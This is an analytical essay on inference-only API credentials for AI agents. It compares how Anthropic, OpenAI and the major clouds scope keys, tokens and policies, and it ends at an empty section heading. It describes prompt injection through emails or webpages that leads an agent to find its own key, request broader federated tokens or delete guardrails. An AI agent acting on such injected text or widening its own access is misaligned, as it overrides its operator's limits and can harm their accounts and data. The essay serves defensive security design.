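# Should AI model providers offer inference-only credentials for agent deployments?

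## What a model API key allows, and what "inference-only" means

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to AI models through an API (application programming interface), a set of operations that a customer's programs can request over a network. Every request must include a credential, usually an API key, which is a long secret string. Most requests are for inference, which means running a trained model on some input to get an output. The companies also let programs manage the customer's account, for example by inviting members, deleting keys, raising spending limits or changing how long the provider keeps data. Some credentials work for both kinds of request. An inference-only credential would let a program run the model and do little else.

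The choice of credential matters more now that customers deploy AI agents, in which a model runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. An agent needs a credential to call a hosted model, and if that credential also permits other actions, the agent may be able to take those too.

### One request, two checks

To get an answer from Claude, Anthropic's model, a program sends a web request to the Messages endpoint (an endpoint is the address of a single operation). According to Anthropic's *API overview* in late 2026, the request has a header containing "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the key, along with headers for the API version and the content type. The body specifies a model and contains the conversation so far.

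The provider's server makes two checks on a request. The first, authentication, establishes who is calling. The server looks up the key and finds the organisation it belongs to, and usually also a workspace (OpenAI's equivalent is a project), which is a subdivision of the account with its own keys and limits. The second, authorization, determines whether that caller may perform the requested operation. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a "principal" access to something, where a principal is the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use.

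The status code shows a caller which check failed. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 401 for a malformed, revoked or expired key and 403 for a key that lacks permission for the resource. *Handle Compliance API errors*, also from Anthropic, makes the same distinction for the company's audit-data interface: an unknown key gets a 401, and a valid key with the wrong scopes gets a 403. A scope is the set of operations a credential may perform. If a program holding an inference-only key tried to remove a member from the account, it should get a 403, because the key is valid but the operation is outside its scope. A provider that checked only whether a key was valid, and then let it do anything, could not offer a credential limited to certain operations.

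Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard for the "Bearer" header, define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. The holder doesn't have to prove anything else. Their standard is for OAuth, a system for delegating access, but they note that the method works for bearer tokens from any source, and API keys fit the description. The server therefore cannot distinguish the customer's program from a thief, or from another program on the same machine that has read the same file.

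Secrets of this kind leak in ordinary ways. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses because servers are likely to log them, and Anthropic's *Authentication* guide warns that anyone who opens a webpage can read a key in its code. A static key works until it expires or someone revokes it, so whoever finds a leaked one can keep using it as long as nobody notices.

Providers have several ways to make a stolen credential less useful, but most don't change its scope. Anthropic's customers can set a key to expire, with presets from three hours to thirty days, and can restrict the network addresses from which it works. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, revoking a key takes effect within a few seconds. Both companies also support workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges an identity token from its cloud platform for a short-lived token from the model provider.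 Anthropic's tokens last an hour by default, according to its *Workload Identity Federation* guide. They are still bearer tokens, and by default they give access to the same endpoints as an ordinary workspace key. A thief who has a broad token for ten minutes may well do more damage than one who has a narrow token for a month.

### What the API exposes

The table sorts the main operations offered by Anthropic and OpenAI into three groups, as a basis for deciding what a narrow key should leave out. It follows Anthropic's overview, Anthropic's *Admin API* guide and OpenAI's published index of operations, all as they stood in late 2026.

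| Group | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Messages, token counting, list of models | Responses, chat completions, embeddings, images, speech, token counting, list of models |
| Stored resources | Batches, files, skills, agents, agent sessions, sandbox environments | Batches, files, skills, vector stores, containers, conversations, fine-tuning jobs |
| Account management | Members, invites, workspaces, keys, service accounts, federation rules, rate limits, usage and cost | Users, invites, projects, roles, keys, service accounts, rate and spend limits, data retention, audit logs |

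A batch is a large set of model requests that the provider processes on its own schedule, for which Anthropic charges half price. Skills are reusable packages that extend what an agent can do. A vector store is a searchable index of documents, and a service account is an identity for a program rather than a person.

Account management differs in kind from the rest because it can change who has access. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the problem with an imaginary user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a certain file, one has to check the list of people who may read it, but also whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. OpenAI's index includes a function that creates a new admin key, so a person who steals an admin key could make a second one and keep access after the customer revokes the first. Anthropic's Admin API cannot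 create keys, but its most powerful token can create service accounts and the federation rules that issue tokens to them, which could let a thief keep access in much the same way. Mistakes in account management can also be permanent, since data deleted through the admin interface is not recoverable, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*.

Providers differ in how strictly they separate administrative endpoints from the rest of the API. OpenAI has a separate kind of key for these endpoints, which cannot call any others, according to its *Admin APIs* guide. Anthropic's Admin API also accepts some keys that can be used to run the model.

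The line between running the model and using stored resources is less clear. A batch is plain inference, except that it runs later and the provider holds the results until someone collects them. OpenAI can also store a model's responses, and its API has operations to retrieve an earlier response, list its inputs or delete it, and to list past chat completions. If a provider grants permission for a whole group of related operations at once, a key meant for running the model might also read what other programs in the same project sent to it. An inference request can also use tools that the provider hosts, such as a search over the customer's uploaded documents, so it may use stored data without calling the file endpoints. How narrow a credential is therefore depends on which operations it covers and, to some extent, on what the provider lets an inference request do.

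### Three meanings of "inference-only"

"Inference-only" has no agreed definition. Jones and Hardt let whoever runs the authorization server define scope names and note that no central registry exists, so two companies can use the same name for different sets of operations. In practice, the phrase can mean at least three things.

Under the **strict** definition, an inference-only credential lets its holder run the model and make the few supporting calls this needs, such as listing models and counting tokens. The holder cannot use it to open files, start hosted agents or access the account. Anthropic issues iPhone and Mac apps an even narrower token, which lasts an hour and authorizes only calls to the Messages API. Anthropic also has a federation scope, `workspace:inference`, which its *WIF reference* describes as covering the inference endpoints of one workspace.

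In the **loose** sense, an inference-only credential can do everything except manage the account. Anthropic's `workspace:developer` scope fits this definition because it covers all non-administrative endpoints in a workspace, including files, skills and managed agents. It might satisfy someone who worries only about an agent deleting keys or inviting strangers, but not someone who worries about the documents other programs have uploaded to the same workspace.

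A product is **nominally** inference-only when it has "inference" in its name but permits more than inference. One of the ready-made permission lists for Amazon's cloud is an example. A customer who picks such a product by its name gets a broader credential than they realize.

From here on, "inference-only" means the strict sense unless otherwise stated. Many agents need more than the strict sense allows, such as those that run inside the provider's sandbox or work through documents already uploaded to the provider. A coding agent that keeps its files on the customer's own machine may need only the Messages endpoint.

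### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The case for narrow credentials rests on least privilege, one of eight principles Saltzer and Schroeder listed for designing secure systems. It means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it leaves fewer programs to audit when a question arises about the misuse of a privilege. For example, if only two programs in a company can delete keys, someone investigating a missing key needs to check only those two.

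Another of the eight is fail-safe defaults, the rule that a system should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system starts by allowing nothing and adds access only when there is a reason to. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to make it refuse something it should allow, which users notice and report. When the mechanism instead works by forbidding things, a mistake tends to let through something it should refuse, and users have no reason to complain.

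In the loose sense, an "inference-only" credential permits everything non-administrative. When a provider adds a new kind of endpoint, such a credential can presumably use it from the first day, even if the customer doesn't know about it. For example, Anthropic's endpoints for hosted agents, still in beta in late 2026, already fall within its developer scope. A strict credential, which lists its permitted operations, can use a new endpoint only after someone adds it to the list.

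The word "default" also has an everyday sense, the setting that applies when nobody chooses. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, use that sense when they restate the old principle, arguing that defaults should be safe because most users won't change them. The setting that a provider preselects for a new key therefore matters for security. The 1975 paper's principle of psychological acceptability, under which protection should be easy enough that people apply it routinely, pulls somewhat the other way. A default that keeps breaking legitimate work fails that test, and users may respond by choosing the broadest option available. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves thought of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

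An ordinary program can often hold a broad key without causing harm, because it makes only the calls written in its code. Unless someone takes over the program or steals the key, the extra permissions go unused. A billing script whose key can delete members won't delete any if its code never makes that call.

An agent has no such list of calls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The surrounding software assembles a prompt from the request, the agent's memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, the software executes it and appends the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The model's output determines at runtime which tools are used, and the same instructions can lead to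 different calls depending on the model and the rest of the prompt.

Some of the text in the prompt comes from strangers. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents built on the pattern of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and found that all four feed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. An attacker can therefore put text in an email or webpage that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Written rules for the agent's behavior offer limited protection, because only the model applies them and later text can override them. The study excludes coding agents, whose tools and permissions the researchers consider more tightly controlled, so its findings may not fully apply to them.

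*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a way around authorization. It describes the attack as a variant of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary with legitimate authority uses that authority on behalf of someone who has none. The request passes both of the provider's checks, because the key is valid and the operation is in scope, even though the person who set the task never wanted it.

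Anthropic's software libraries read the key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a running program. An agent that can run shell commands in the same environment can usually read that variable too. It can then send the key to any endpoint that accepts it, even if no programmer wrote code to make that call. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a separate process that the agent's tools cannot reach. Otherwise, an agent that can read the key can do anything to the account that the key permits.

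### Three questions in one

Whether providers "should offer" inference-only credentials is really three questions, and a person could reasonably answer yes to one and no to another.

The least demanding question is whether such credentials should exist at all. The provider would have to build a scope and enforce it, and customers who need more access could ignore it.

Whether inference-only credentials should be the default for agents is a harder question, because a default also affects people who have made no decision. It would protect customers who never look at the setting, but agents that use files, batches or hosted sessions would get 403 errors. The answer depends largely on how many agents need more than inference, and on what developers do when a restricted key blocks a request.

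Surapani and colleagues assign the job of provisioning credentials to the operator, the organisation that configures the agent and takes responsibility for running it, which here means the customer. But the customer can only choose from the scopes that the provider's servers enforce. If none is narrow enough, the customer's remaining option is to put its own server between the agent and the provider and do the second check there.

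## How Anthropic and OpenAI limit what a key can do

Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers create credentials that are inference-only in the strict sense, but neither makes them the default. An OpenAI customer creates one by changing a setting while creating a key. An Anthropic customer has to set up workload identity federation first, because Anthropic's static keys have no setting for which operations they allow. Anthropic redesigned its keys in the summer of 2026, and some of the new ones can manage the whole account as well as run the model.

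### Anthropic's static keys

Until August 2026, Anthropic's ordinary API keys were workspace keys. A workspace key belongs to a workspace rather than to a person or program. It works only in that workspace and keeps working after the employee who created it leaves the company. Anthropic added two other types on 27 August, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A personal key acts as the user who created it, with that user's roles and permissions. A service account key acts as a service account, which an administrator must create first. If the customer removes the user or archives the service account, the key stops working.

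By late November, Anthropic was calling workspace keys "legacy" and advising customers to replace them with one of the new types or with federation. There is a good case for the change, because the new keys tie every request to a named account. Nobody feels responsible for a workspace key that still works after its owner has left, and a company with dozens of these keys may not know which program uses which.

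Personal and service account keys also brought a new risk. Whoever creates one can limit it to a single workspace or leave it unbound, so that it works in every workspace the account behind it can reach. Anthropic's Admin API, which manages the account, rejects the limited keys but accepts unbound ones, which have the same permissions as the account behind them. An administrator's unbound key can therefore invite people, change their roles, remove them and disable other programs' keys. A legacy workspace key can't do any of this.

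Suppose an administrator creates a personal key to try out an agent and doesn't pick a workspace. The agent's first request fails with a 400 error, because requests made with such a key must name a workspace. The error message gives two fixes, either adding a header with the workspace's ID or using a key that belongs to one workspace. If the administrator adds the header, the agent works, but its key can still manage the account. In Anthropic's Python library, the object that sends messages to Claude also has the functions for managing the organisation, so the agent could change a colleague's role with one line of code.

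Even this key has limits. The Admin API can't create API keys or remove a member who has the admin role, and its endpoints for service accounts and federation accept only a special administrative token. Of Anthropic's five organisation roles, only the owners and admins can manage users, so a developer's unbound key shouldn't be able to change anyone's role. But developers can manage API keys, so the key might be able to disable keys that other programs depend on.

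Customers who follow Anthropic's advice won't give an agent an administrator's key. It recommends personal keys for a person's own development work, service account keys for anything shared or automated, and a single workspace for each integration unless it needs more. Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* tells customers to give a new service account the developer role. But Anthropic describes no check that would stop an administrator from ignoring this advice.

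The mistake is also hard to spot afterwards. Admin API keys begin with `sk-ant-admin`, which makes them easy to recognise in a file or a log. Anthropic says its other keys begin with `sk-ant-api` and doesn't distinguish between types, so an administrator's unbound key probably looks just like a harmless one. An administrator can check by listing the organisation's keys through the Admin API, which shows the account each key acts as and whether it works in one workspace or across the organisation. But a list filtered by workspace leaves out unbound keys, so someone who audits the workspaces one at a time will miss them.

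A key limited to one workspace is inference-only only in the loose sense. The form for creating a key has fields for a name, an expiry date, a linked account and, optionally, a workspace, but none for the operations the key should allow. The Admin API reports a "scope" for each key, but this only identifies where the key works. A single-workspace key can therefore read the workspace's files, change its skills and start hosted agents.

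One way around this is to give the agent its own empty workspace, since Anthropic confines a workspace-bound key to that workspace's resources. The agent could still create files and hosted agents there, but it would have nobody else's documents to read. An unbound service account key would undo this precaution, because Anthropic makes every service account a member of the organisation's default workspace, and a program holding such a key could read whatever the company keeps there.

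Anthropic already offers static keys with selectable scopes to companies that subscribe to Claude Enterprise, a version of Claude's apps for large organisations. These companies choose an administrative key's scopes when they create it, according to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*. In November 2026 they could choose from sixteen scopes, including separate ones for reading the list of members and for changing it. A call outside the key's scopes returns a 403 error that lists the scopes the key has and the ones the endpoint needs. API customers can't choose scopes for their Admin API keys, each of which has full access to every endpoint that accepts such keys.

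### Federation, step by step

According to Anthropic, an administrator sets up workload identity federation by creating three records in Anthropic's web console. The issuer record names an identity provider that Anthropic should trust, such as GitHub or the customer's cloud platform. The service account gives the program an identity at Anthropic. The federation rule specifies which identity tokens to accept, which service account the program may act as, and what scope it gets and for how long.

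Take a program that runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, whenever someone changes the main branch of a company's code. The exchange then goes like this:

1. GitHub gives the job a signed identity token. The token names GitHub as its issuer and identifies the repository and branch that the job is running for.
2. Anthropic's software library sends the identity token to Anthropic, together with the ID of the federation rule it wants to use.
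3. Anthropic checks the signature against GitHub's public keys and compares the token's contents with the rule. A job from a different repository or branch fails here.
4. Anthropic returns an access token that acts as the rule's service account and carries the rule's scope.
5. The library sends the access token with every request, and starts trying to renew it two minutes before it expires.

The time left on a program's identity token limits how long its access token can last. According to Anthropic's *Update Federation Rule*, the access token's lifetime in seconds is at most max(60, min(*L*, 2*R*)), where *L* is the lifetime set in the rule (from one minute to a day, 3,600 seconds by default) and *R* is the time left on the identity token. With the default *L* and four minutes left on the identity token, the access token lasts at most 480 seconds. By default, Anthropic also accepts an identity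 token that carries a unique ID only once, so a thief who copies it after the program has used it can't use it again.

A forgotten static key can bypass these limits. Anthropic's libraries look for credentials in a fixed order and use a key in the program's environment before trying federation. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a leftover key "silently shadows federation". A company might set up a narrow scope for its agent and then unknowingly run the agent on an old key. Developers can check which credential a program is using by running a command-line tool from Anthropic.

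The second step, where the program picks the rule, has another weak point. Anthropic checks that the identity token fits the chosen rule and doesn't search for others. If a broader rule accepts the same identity, an agent that can read a fresh identity token could presumably use it to request an access token with broader permissions. Keeping the rule's ID secret is unlikely to help, because Anthropic tells customers that the configuration file containing it is safe to commit with their code. To confine an agent, an administrator therefore has to make sure that no broader rule accepts its identity.

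### What the scopes allow

In November 2026, Anthropic listed four scopes for federated tokens. The looser `workspace:developer` scope grants the same access as a workspace key. The stricter `workspace:inference` scope also covers a chat endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The `org:admin` scope opens the Admin API for the whole organisation, and `workspace:manage_tunnels` lets a token manage network tunnels, which few agents would need to do.

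A federated token can do only what both its scope and its service account's role allow, so a `workspace:developer` token can't call the Admin API even if its service account is an administrator. An unbound static key for the same service account has all of the administrator's permissions, which makes it far more dangerous than the token.

Customers have to request the narrow scope, because new rules get `workspace:developer` by default and Anthropic's setup wizard fills in the same scope. The wizard suggests a token lifetime of ten minutes, well below the hour that the API otherwise allows, but this doesn't limit what the token can do before it expires. The default scope matters if most customers leave it unchanged.

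Anthropic also has no scope limited to a single resource or to read-only access. An agent that needs inference and one stored file has to get `workspace:developer`, which lets it read, change or delete everything else in the workspace.

Even a token limited to `workspace:inference` might let an agent read stored files. A request to the Messages endpoint can load a skill or refer to a file that someone uploaded earlier. The token's holder can't list the workspace's files, but if it learned a file's ID some other way, it could perhaps put the ID in a message and ask Claude to repeat the contents. It is unclear from Anthropic's description of the scope whether this would work, so a cautious customer would still keep sensitive files in a separate workspace.

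Anthropic added the narrow scope, `workspace:inference`, to its documentation between 7 June and 20 September 2026. On 7 June, Anthropic listed only `workspace:developer` and a scope for tunnels, and told customers that finer-grained scopes weren't available. Ten days later, Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced the general release of federation and promised least-privilege access through "fine-grained scopes". The new scope may have been added with that release. The release notes have no entry for it between 28 May and 3 September, but they have none for the general release of federation either, so they don't narrow the date down much.

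Between early June and autumn, Anthropic added an inference-only credential for programs on a server to its documentation.

Anthropic's instructions for creating static keys still offered no choice of operations on 24 November, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list no such change between 22 September and 9 November. A customer who wants `workspace:inference` therefore needs an identity provider that can issue signed tokens. This takes modest setup for a company that already uses GitHub or a large cloud platform. It's a bigger obstacle for someone running an assistant like OpenClaw on a home computer, where there may be no identity provider. That person's agent is also likely to share a machine with their private files and passwords.

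### Administrative tokens and app tokens

Anthropic is more careful with `org:admin`. A program can get administrative tokens through federation, but only a person can create the rule that allows this, using the web console. Anthropic calls this step "a deliberate human action". With an administrative token, the program can create more federation rules, but only with the `workspace:developer` or `workspace:inference` scope. It also can't change the issuer record behind a more powerful rule.

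If a thief used a stolen `org:admin` token to create a new rule, the tokens from that rule would therefore work only for models and stored resources, not for managing the account. The thief could still do a lot of harm before the stolen token expired, such as removing members or changing their roles.

Anthropic has at least one defense aimed at agents themselves. It refuses requests to change a federation rule if they come from a Claude sandbox (an isolated environment where an agent runs code) that has restricted network access. So an agent can't widen its own scope from such a sandbox, even if it has found an administrative token.

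An administrator's unbound personal key bypasses much of this caution. The administrator can create one by making an ordinary key without choosing a workspace, and nobody has to create a special rule or select an administrative scope.

Anthropic's narrowest credential is the Messages-only token for iPhone and Mac apps. The developer registers the app with Anthropic. Each installed copy then uses App Attest, an Apple service, to prove that it is a genuine, unmodified build, and Anthropic issues the device a token for the developer's workspace. The developer therefore doesn't have to ship an API key inside the app, where any user could try to extract it.

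An agent that reads messages from strangers poses a similar problem, because someone other than the customer may end up controlling how it uses its credential. Only apps on Apple platforms can use App Attest, so it can't help an agent on a server. But Anthropic already uses it to enforce a scope even narrower than `workspace:inference`. Anthropic would have to decide to offer a similar scope on static keys, and it might have reasons not to, such as wanting customers to give up static keys altogether.

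### OpenAI's permission levels

OpenAI lets customers limit a static key directly. In late 2026, a customer creating a project key could choose among three permission levels. **All**, the default, covers every endpoint a project key can reach. **Restricted** lets the customer set permissions separately for each group of endpoints. **Read Only** lets a program read data but not change it.

To make an inference-only key, the customer chooses Restricted and grants permission to send requests to models. The customer normally also grants read access to the list of models, and can leave every other permission off. This option doesn't require an identity provider, so someone running an agent on a home computer can use it.

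OpenAI's Read Only level doesn't suit an agent, since a Read Only key is nearly the opposite of an inference-only key. The key could presumably still open stored files, but OpenAI would probably refuse a request for a model's answer because that isn't a read operation.

Besides inference, an All key covers the project's stored resources, including uploaded files, past model responses and fine-tuning jobs. Suppose a company gives All keys to two agents in the same project, one that answers customers and one that reviews contracts. An attacker who takes over the customer-service agent could then look through the contracts and start fine-tuning jobs, which train a customized version of a model at the company's expense. An All key gives similar access to Anthropic's `workspace:developer`.

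OpenAI also has service accounts, which let a program have a key that doesn't belong to an employee. Agents need permission levels on these keys, but the form for creating them has no permission controls, and a new key presumably starts with the same access as an All key. A customer setting up an agent may then have to choose between a broad key that belongs to the program and a narrow one that belongs to an employee, and neither suits a system that has to run for years.

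### Admin keys and federation at OpenAI

OpenAI's administrative endpoints accept only Admin keys, which work nowhere else, so no single OpenAI key can both run the model and change who belongs to the account.

This separation makes it obvious when a developer has given an agent an Admin key by mistake, because the agent can't get any answers from the model. With Anthropic's unbound key, the developer can fix the first error by adding a header, and after that nothing seems wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred systems that fail by refusing access, as OpenAI's does. The separation doesn't help a customer who stores an Admin key on the same machine as the agent, because an agent that can read its own key can probably read the Admin key too.

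OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's federation rule is a mapping. A mapping can narrow what the resulting token may do but can't include administrative scopes, so a mistake in one can't give an agent control of the account. But programs that manage the account can't use federation to do so, and presumably still need a static Admin key. Anthropic allows federation for such programs and relies on a person to approve it. OpenAI's rule is safer for agents, though Anthropic's may well be safer for the few programs that have to administer an account.

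Customers can also have another company handle the exchange. Aembit's *Configure an OpenAI WIF Credential Provider* describes how Aembit, which supplies programs with credentials, can act as the identity provider and obtain OpenAI's tokens for them. This might suit customers whose own systems don't issue identity tokens, but they would have to trust one more company.

OpenAI starts from a narrower default for Codex, its coding agent. According to the *Codex federation rule reference*, a Codex token gets four scopes if an administrator doesn't specify any. Three concern the account's identity, and the fourth permits local use of Codex. An administrator who sets the scopes through the Admin API must keep the fourth and can't add others. A federation rule also can't give a token a permission that the account behind it lacks. The reference covers ChatGPT workspaces, not API projects, so the rules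 for API mappings may differ.

OpenAI can make this default narrow because it knows what a Codex token is for. When a customer creates a general API key, the provider doesn't know whether the program will only run a model or will also manage files and train models. This may be why both companies give such keys broad access by default. That justification is weaker when the customer could tell the provider, when creating the key, that it is for an agent.

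### One agent with five different credentials

An agent that reads a company's support email and drafts replies needs only inference from the provider. If an email contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them, it could find its own credential and use it to try requests other than inference.

The table shows which requests would succeed with each of five credentials, if the Restricted key has only the two permissions for inference and the agent doesn't already know the ID of any stored file. The "limit" is a cap on how much the customer's programs can use the API or spend on it. An administrator's unbound key can very probably raise a workspace's rate limit, because Anthropic's Admin API accepts that key and includes functions for setting the limit. For Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's permission system controls access instead.

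| Credential the agent holds | Run the model | Read stored files | Change a member's role | Raise a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: administrator's unbound key | Yes, if the request names a workspace | Yes, in any workspace the administrator can use | Yes | Very probably, for a workspace |
| Anthropic: workspace-bound key | Yes | Yes, in that workspace | No | No |
| Anthropic: `workspace:inference` token | Yes | No | No | No |
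| OpenAI: All key | Yes | Yes, in that project | No | No |
| OpenAI: Restricted key | Yes | No | No | No |

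## How cloud platforms, other providers and gateways limit inference access

Many companies use Claude or GPT models through an Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account, where the cloud's permission system controls what each program may do. Amazon and Google cloud customers can write a strict inference-only permission in a few lines. Most of the ready-made permissions are broader, including some with "inference" in their names. A few smaller hosts offer keys with narrow permissions, and a customer whose provider doesn't can put a gateway between its programs and the provider.

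### Permissions as lists of named actions

AWS, Amazon's cloud, has a permission system called IAM (Identity and Access Management), which gives every operation a name, called an action. A customer writes a policy that allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, and attaches it to the identity that a program uses. The program can do only what a policy allows. If one policy allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied.

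Claude Platform on AWS gives AWS customers access to Anthropic's API and uses AWS IAM to control permissions. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *IAM actions for Claude Platform on AWS* listed the IAM action required for each operation. For example, sending a message to Claude requires `CreateInference`, and deleting a file requires `DeleteFile`. The platform refuses any operation that isn't on the list.

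A policy can't allow only part of an action. `GetFile`, for example, covers both looking up a file's details and downloading its contents, so a customer can't allow one without the other. A policy can be limited to a workspace but not to an individual file, so an agent that needs one stored file gets access to every file in the workspace, as it would with Anthropic's developer scope.

Policies can also contain wildcards. `Get*` matches every action whose name starts with "Get", and Anthropic chose the names so that `Get*` and `List*` together cover exactly the read actions. This suits an auditor, who needs to see everything without changing it, but it is too broad for an agent that only runs a model, because the wildcards also let it read data that other programs have stored.

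### A managed policy and a five-action policy

AWS publishes five managed policies for the platform, which are ready-made lists of permissions that customers can attach. Anthropic describes one of them, `AnthropicInferenceAccess`, as the narrowest policy sufficient to run inference. It allows its holder to send messages, count tokens, and create, cancel and delete batches. It also includes both wildcards and applies to every workspace.

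An agent with this policy can download any stored file or skill. It can read other agents' memory stores and the records of their past sessions. It can also read the results of other programs' batches and delete those batches. It can't change files, skills or agents, and it can't read the passwords that agents keep in vaults, because the API never returns them. The policy is inference-only in name, but it gives far more access than the strict definition allows.

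Anthropic also publishes a sample policy for a program that runs inference in one workspace. It has five actions: `CreateInference`, `CountTokens`, `GetModel`, `ListModels` and `GetWorkspace`. The policy meets the strict definition, except arguably for `GetWorkspace`, which reads the workspace's own details.

AWS's *IAM policies* has a sample with the same title, also described as granting "minimal permissions". In August 2026, the AWS sample still used the wildcards `Get*` and `List*`, where Anthropic's later version names three specific actions. Elsewhere in the same guide, AWS advises against these wildcards because they would allow `GetFile` and "other reads you may not intend". An agent set up with AWS's sample could read every file in the workspace.

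| Operation | `AnthropicInferenceAccess` | AWS's sample, August 2026 | Anthropic's five actions, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send messages, count tokens, look up models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create, cancel or delete batches | Yes | No | No |
| Read batch results | Yes | Yes | No |
| Download files and skills | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read agents' memory and past sessions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change files, skills or agents | No | No | No |
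| Log in with an API key | Yes | No | No |
| Workspaces covered | All | One | One |

The "No" for API keys in the last column could cause trouble, because a program that uses an API key needs a separate action, `CallWithBearerToken`, which the five-action policy leaves out. The policy works as written only for programs that sign their requests with SigV4, AWS's own method, which never sends the secret over the network. If a program uses an API key, the platform refuses its request before checking whether it may run a model. The right fix is to add one more statement to the policy, but a developer in a hurry might switch to `AnthropicInferenceAccess` instead, which includes the missing action and would also make the error go away.

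A policy that uses wildcards also grants more access over time, much as Anthropic's developer scope does. If Anthropic added a new kind of stored resource under a "Get" action, a program with `Get*` could read it, while the five-action policy would still allow only the same five actions.

AWS could publish a narrower managed policy for inference. Its managed policy for programs that run agents' sandboxes on a customer's own machines already lists just six actions, with no wildcards. A similar policy for inference would need only the five actions in Anthropic's sample plus `CallWithBearerToken`.

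Reads of stored data may also be hard to detect afterwards. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, divides operations into management events and data events. Anthropic classes vault operations as management events so that CloudTrail logs them by default. It classes file downloads and reads of agents' memory as data events, so a customer probably has to turn on logging for these before a theft to have a record of it.

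### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is Amazon's older service for running models from several companies, and it has its own API keys. In July 2026, AWS's *API keys* page described two types. A short-term key lasts up to twelve hours and has the permissions of whoever generated it. A long-term key lasts until a chosen expiry date and belongs to an IAM user created for it.

AWS's instructions for creating a long-term key from the command line attach the managed policy `AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess` to that user. Despite the name, AWS's *AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess* listed dozens of actions as of April 2026. Besides running models, the key's holder can delete custom models, buy reserved capacity and start jobs that train custom models. The holder can also list the roles in the customer's AWS account, which would help an intruder decide what to attack next.

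The policy also lets its holder change or delete guardrails, the filters customers use to block certain content in a model's inputs or outputs. If a company gives its agent this key, the agent can remove any guardrail the company relies on to control it.

AWS recommends long-term keys only for exploration and short-term keys for production, but a short-term key doesn't necessarily grant fewer permissions. If an administrator generates one in the web console and pastes it into an agent's settings, the agent can presumably do whatever the administrator can do in Bedrock until the key expires. The key is inference-only if the agent's own server generates it and the server's role allows only running models.

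A customer who attaches a managed policy also accepts AWS's later changes to it. AWS created `AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess` in June 2025, and the policy had reached version 8 by April 2026. AWS checks each request against the current default version, so a key that a company created in 2025 may have permissions in 2026 that nobody at the company has reviewed.

Bedrock's newer endpoint, Mantle, has an AWS-managed policy for inference called *AmazonBedrockMantleInferenceAccess*. As of April 2026, the policy combined `CreateInference` with `Get*` and `List*`, the same pattern as in the policy for Claude. It applies to all of the customer's projects. AWS seems to consider read access harmless enough to include in any inference policy. That may be reasonable for a developer who wants to explore, but an agent that only answers email doesn't need read access.

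### Microsoft and Google

On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, customers run models through a service called Foundry. In June 2026 Microsoft warned that Foundry's static API keys give full access to a resource (the unit in which a customer sets up models) and can't be limited to particular actions. A key can start fine-tuning jobs as well as run a model. To give a program narrower access, a customer has to use Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, and assign the program a role.

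Azure separates the control plane, where customers set up and configure resources, from the data plane, where they use them. Microsoft counts building agents, running evaluations and fine-tuning as data-plane work, as well as inference. Foundry User, which Microsoft calls the least-privilege role in Foundry, covers all the data-plane actions in a project, so it is inference-only in the loose sense.

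Another ready-made Azure role, Cognitive Services OpenAI User, comes closer to the strict sense. Microsoft said in December 2025 that a program with this role can run models but can't see the resource's keys, deploy new models or upload training data. The full definition, published in Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for AI + machine learning* in April 2026, also allows the program to read files and perform every operation on assistants and responses. Those operations appear to include changes and deletions, even though Microsoft's description of the role says its holders "can't make any changes". Microsoft also tells Foundry customers not to use any role whose name starts with "Cognitive Services", so many customers may never consider this one.

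Azure's role restrictions also don't apply to its keys, so a program that can look up a key can use it to do things its role doesn't allow. The Cognitive Services User role, whose name differs from the narrower role's by one word, lets its holder list the keys. So does a sample role that Microsoft offers for people who should only be able to build agents. Customers can prevent this bypass by turning off key-based access.

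Google offers its Gemini models through the Gemini API, which developers access with a key, and through Vertex AI, a Google cloud service with a permission system similar to Amazon's. In September 2026, Google was tying new Gemini keys to a service account and limiting them to the Gemini API by default, so that a stolen key could not open Google's other services. A customer can also limit the network addresses, websites or apps from which a key works. But Google described no way to limit a key to certain operations within the Gemini API, and it warned that a thief could use a key to "access private resources".

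Vertex AI allows much finer control. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM*, as of March 2026, describes an example custom role with a single permission, `aiplatform.endpoints.predict`. A customer can grant a service account this role on just one endpoint, a deployed model that programs can call. The service account can get predictions from that model but can't change or remove it. This is even narrower than the five-action policy for Claude, because the program can't list the other models. Google recommends custom roles because its ready-made ones "often contain more permissions than you need".

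All three clouds therefore offer strict or nearly strict permissions, but customers usually have to know which ones to request. A company with a security team that writes its own policies can manage this, but a developer who wants a working agent quickly will probably choose whatever option has "inference" or "user" in its name.

### Providers that split inference from management

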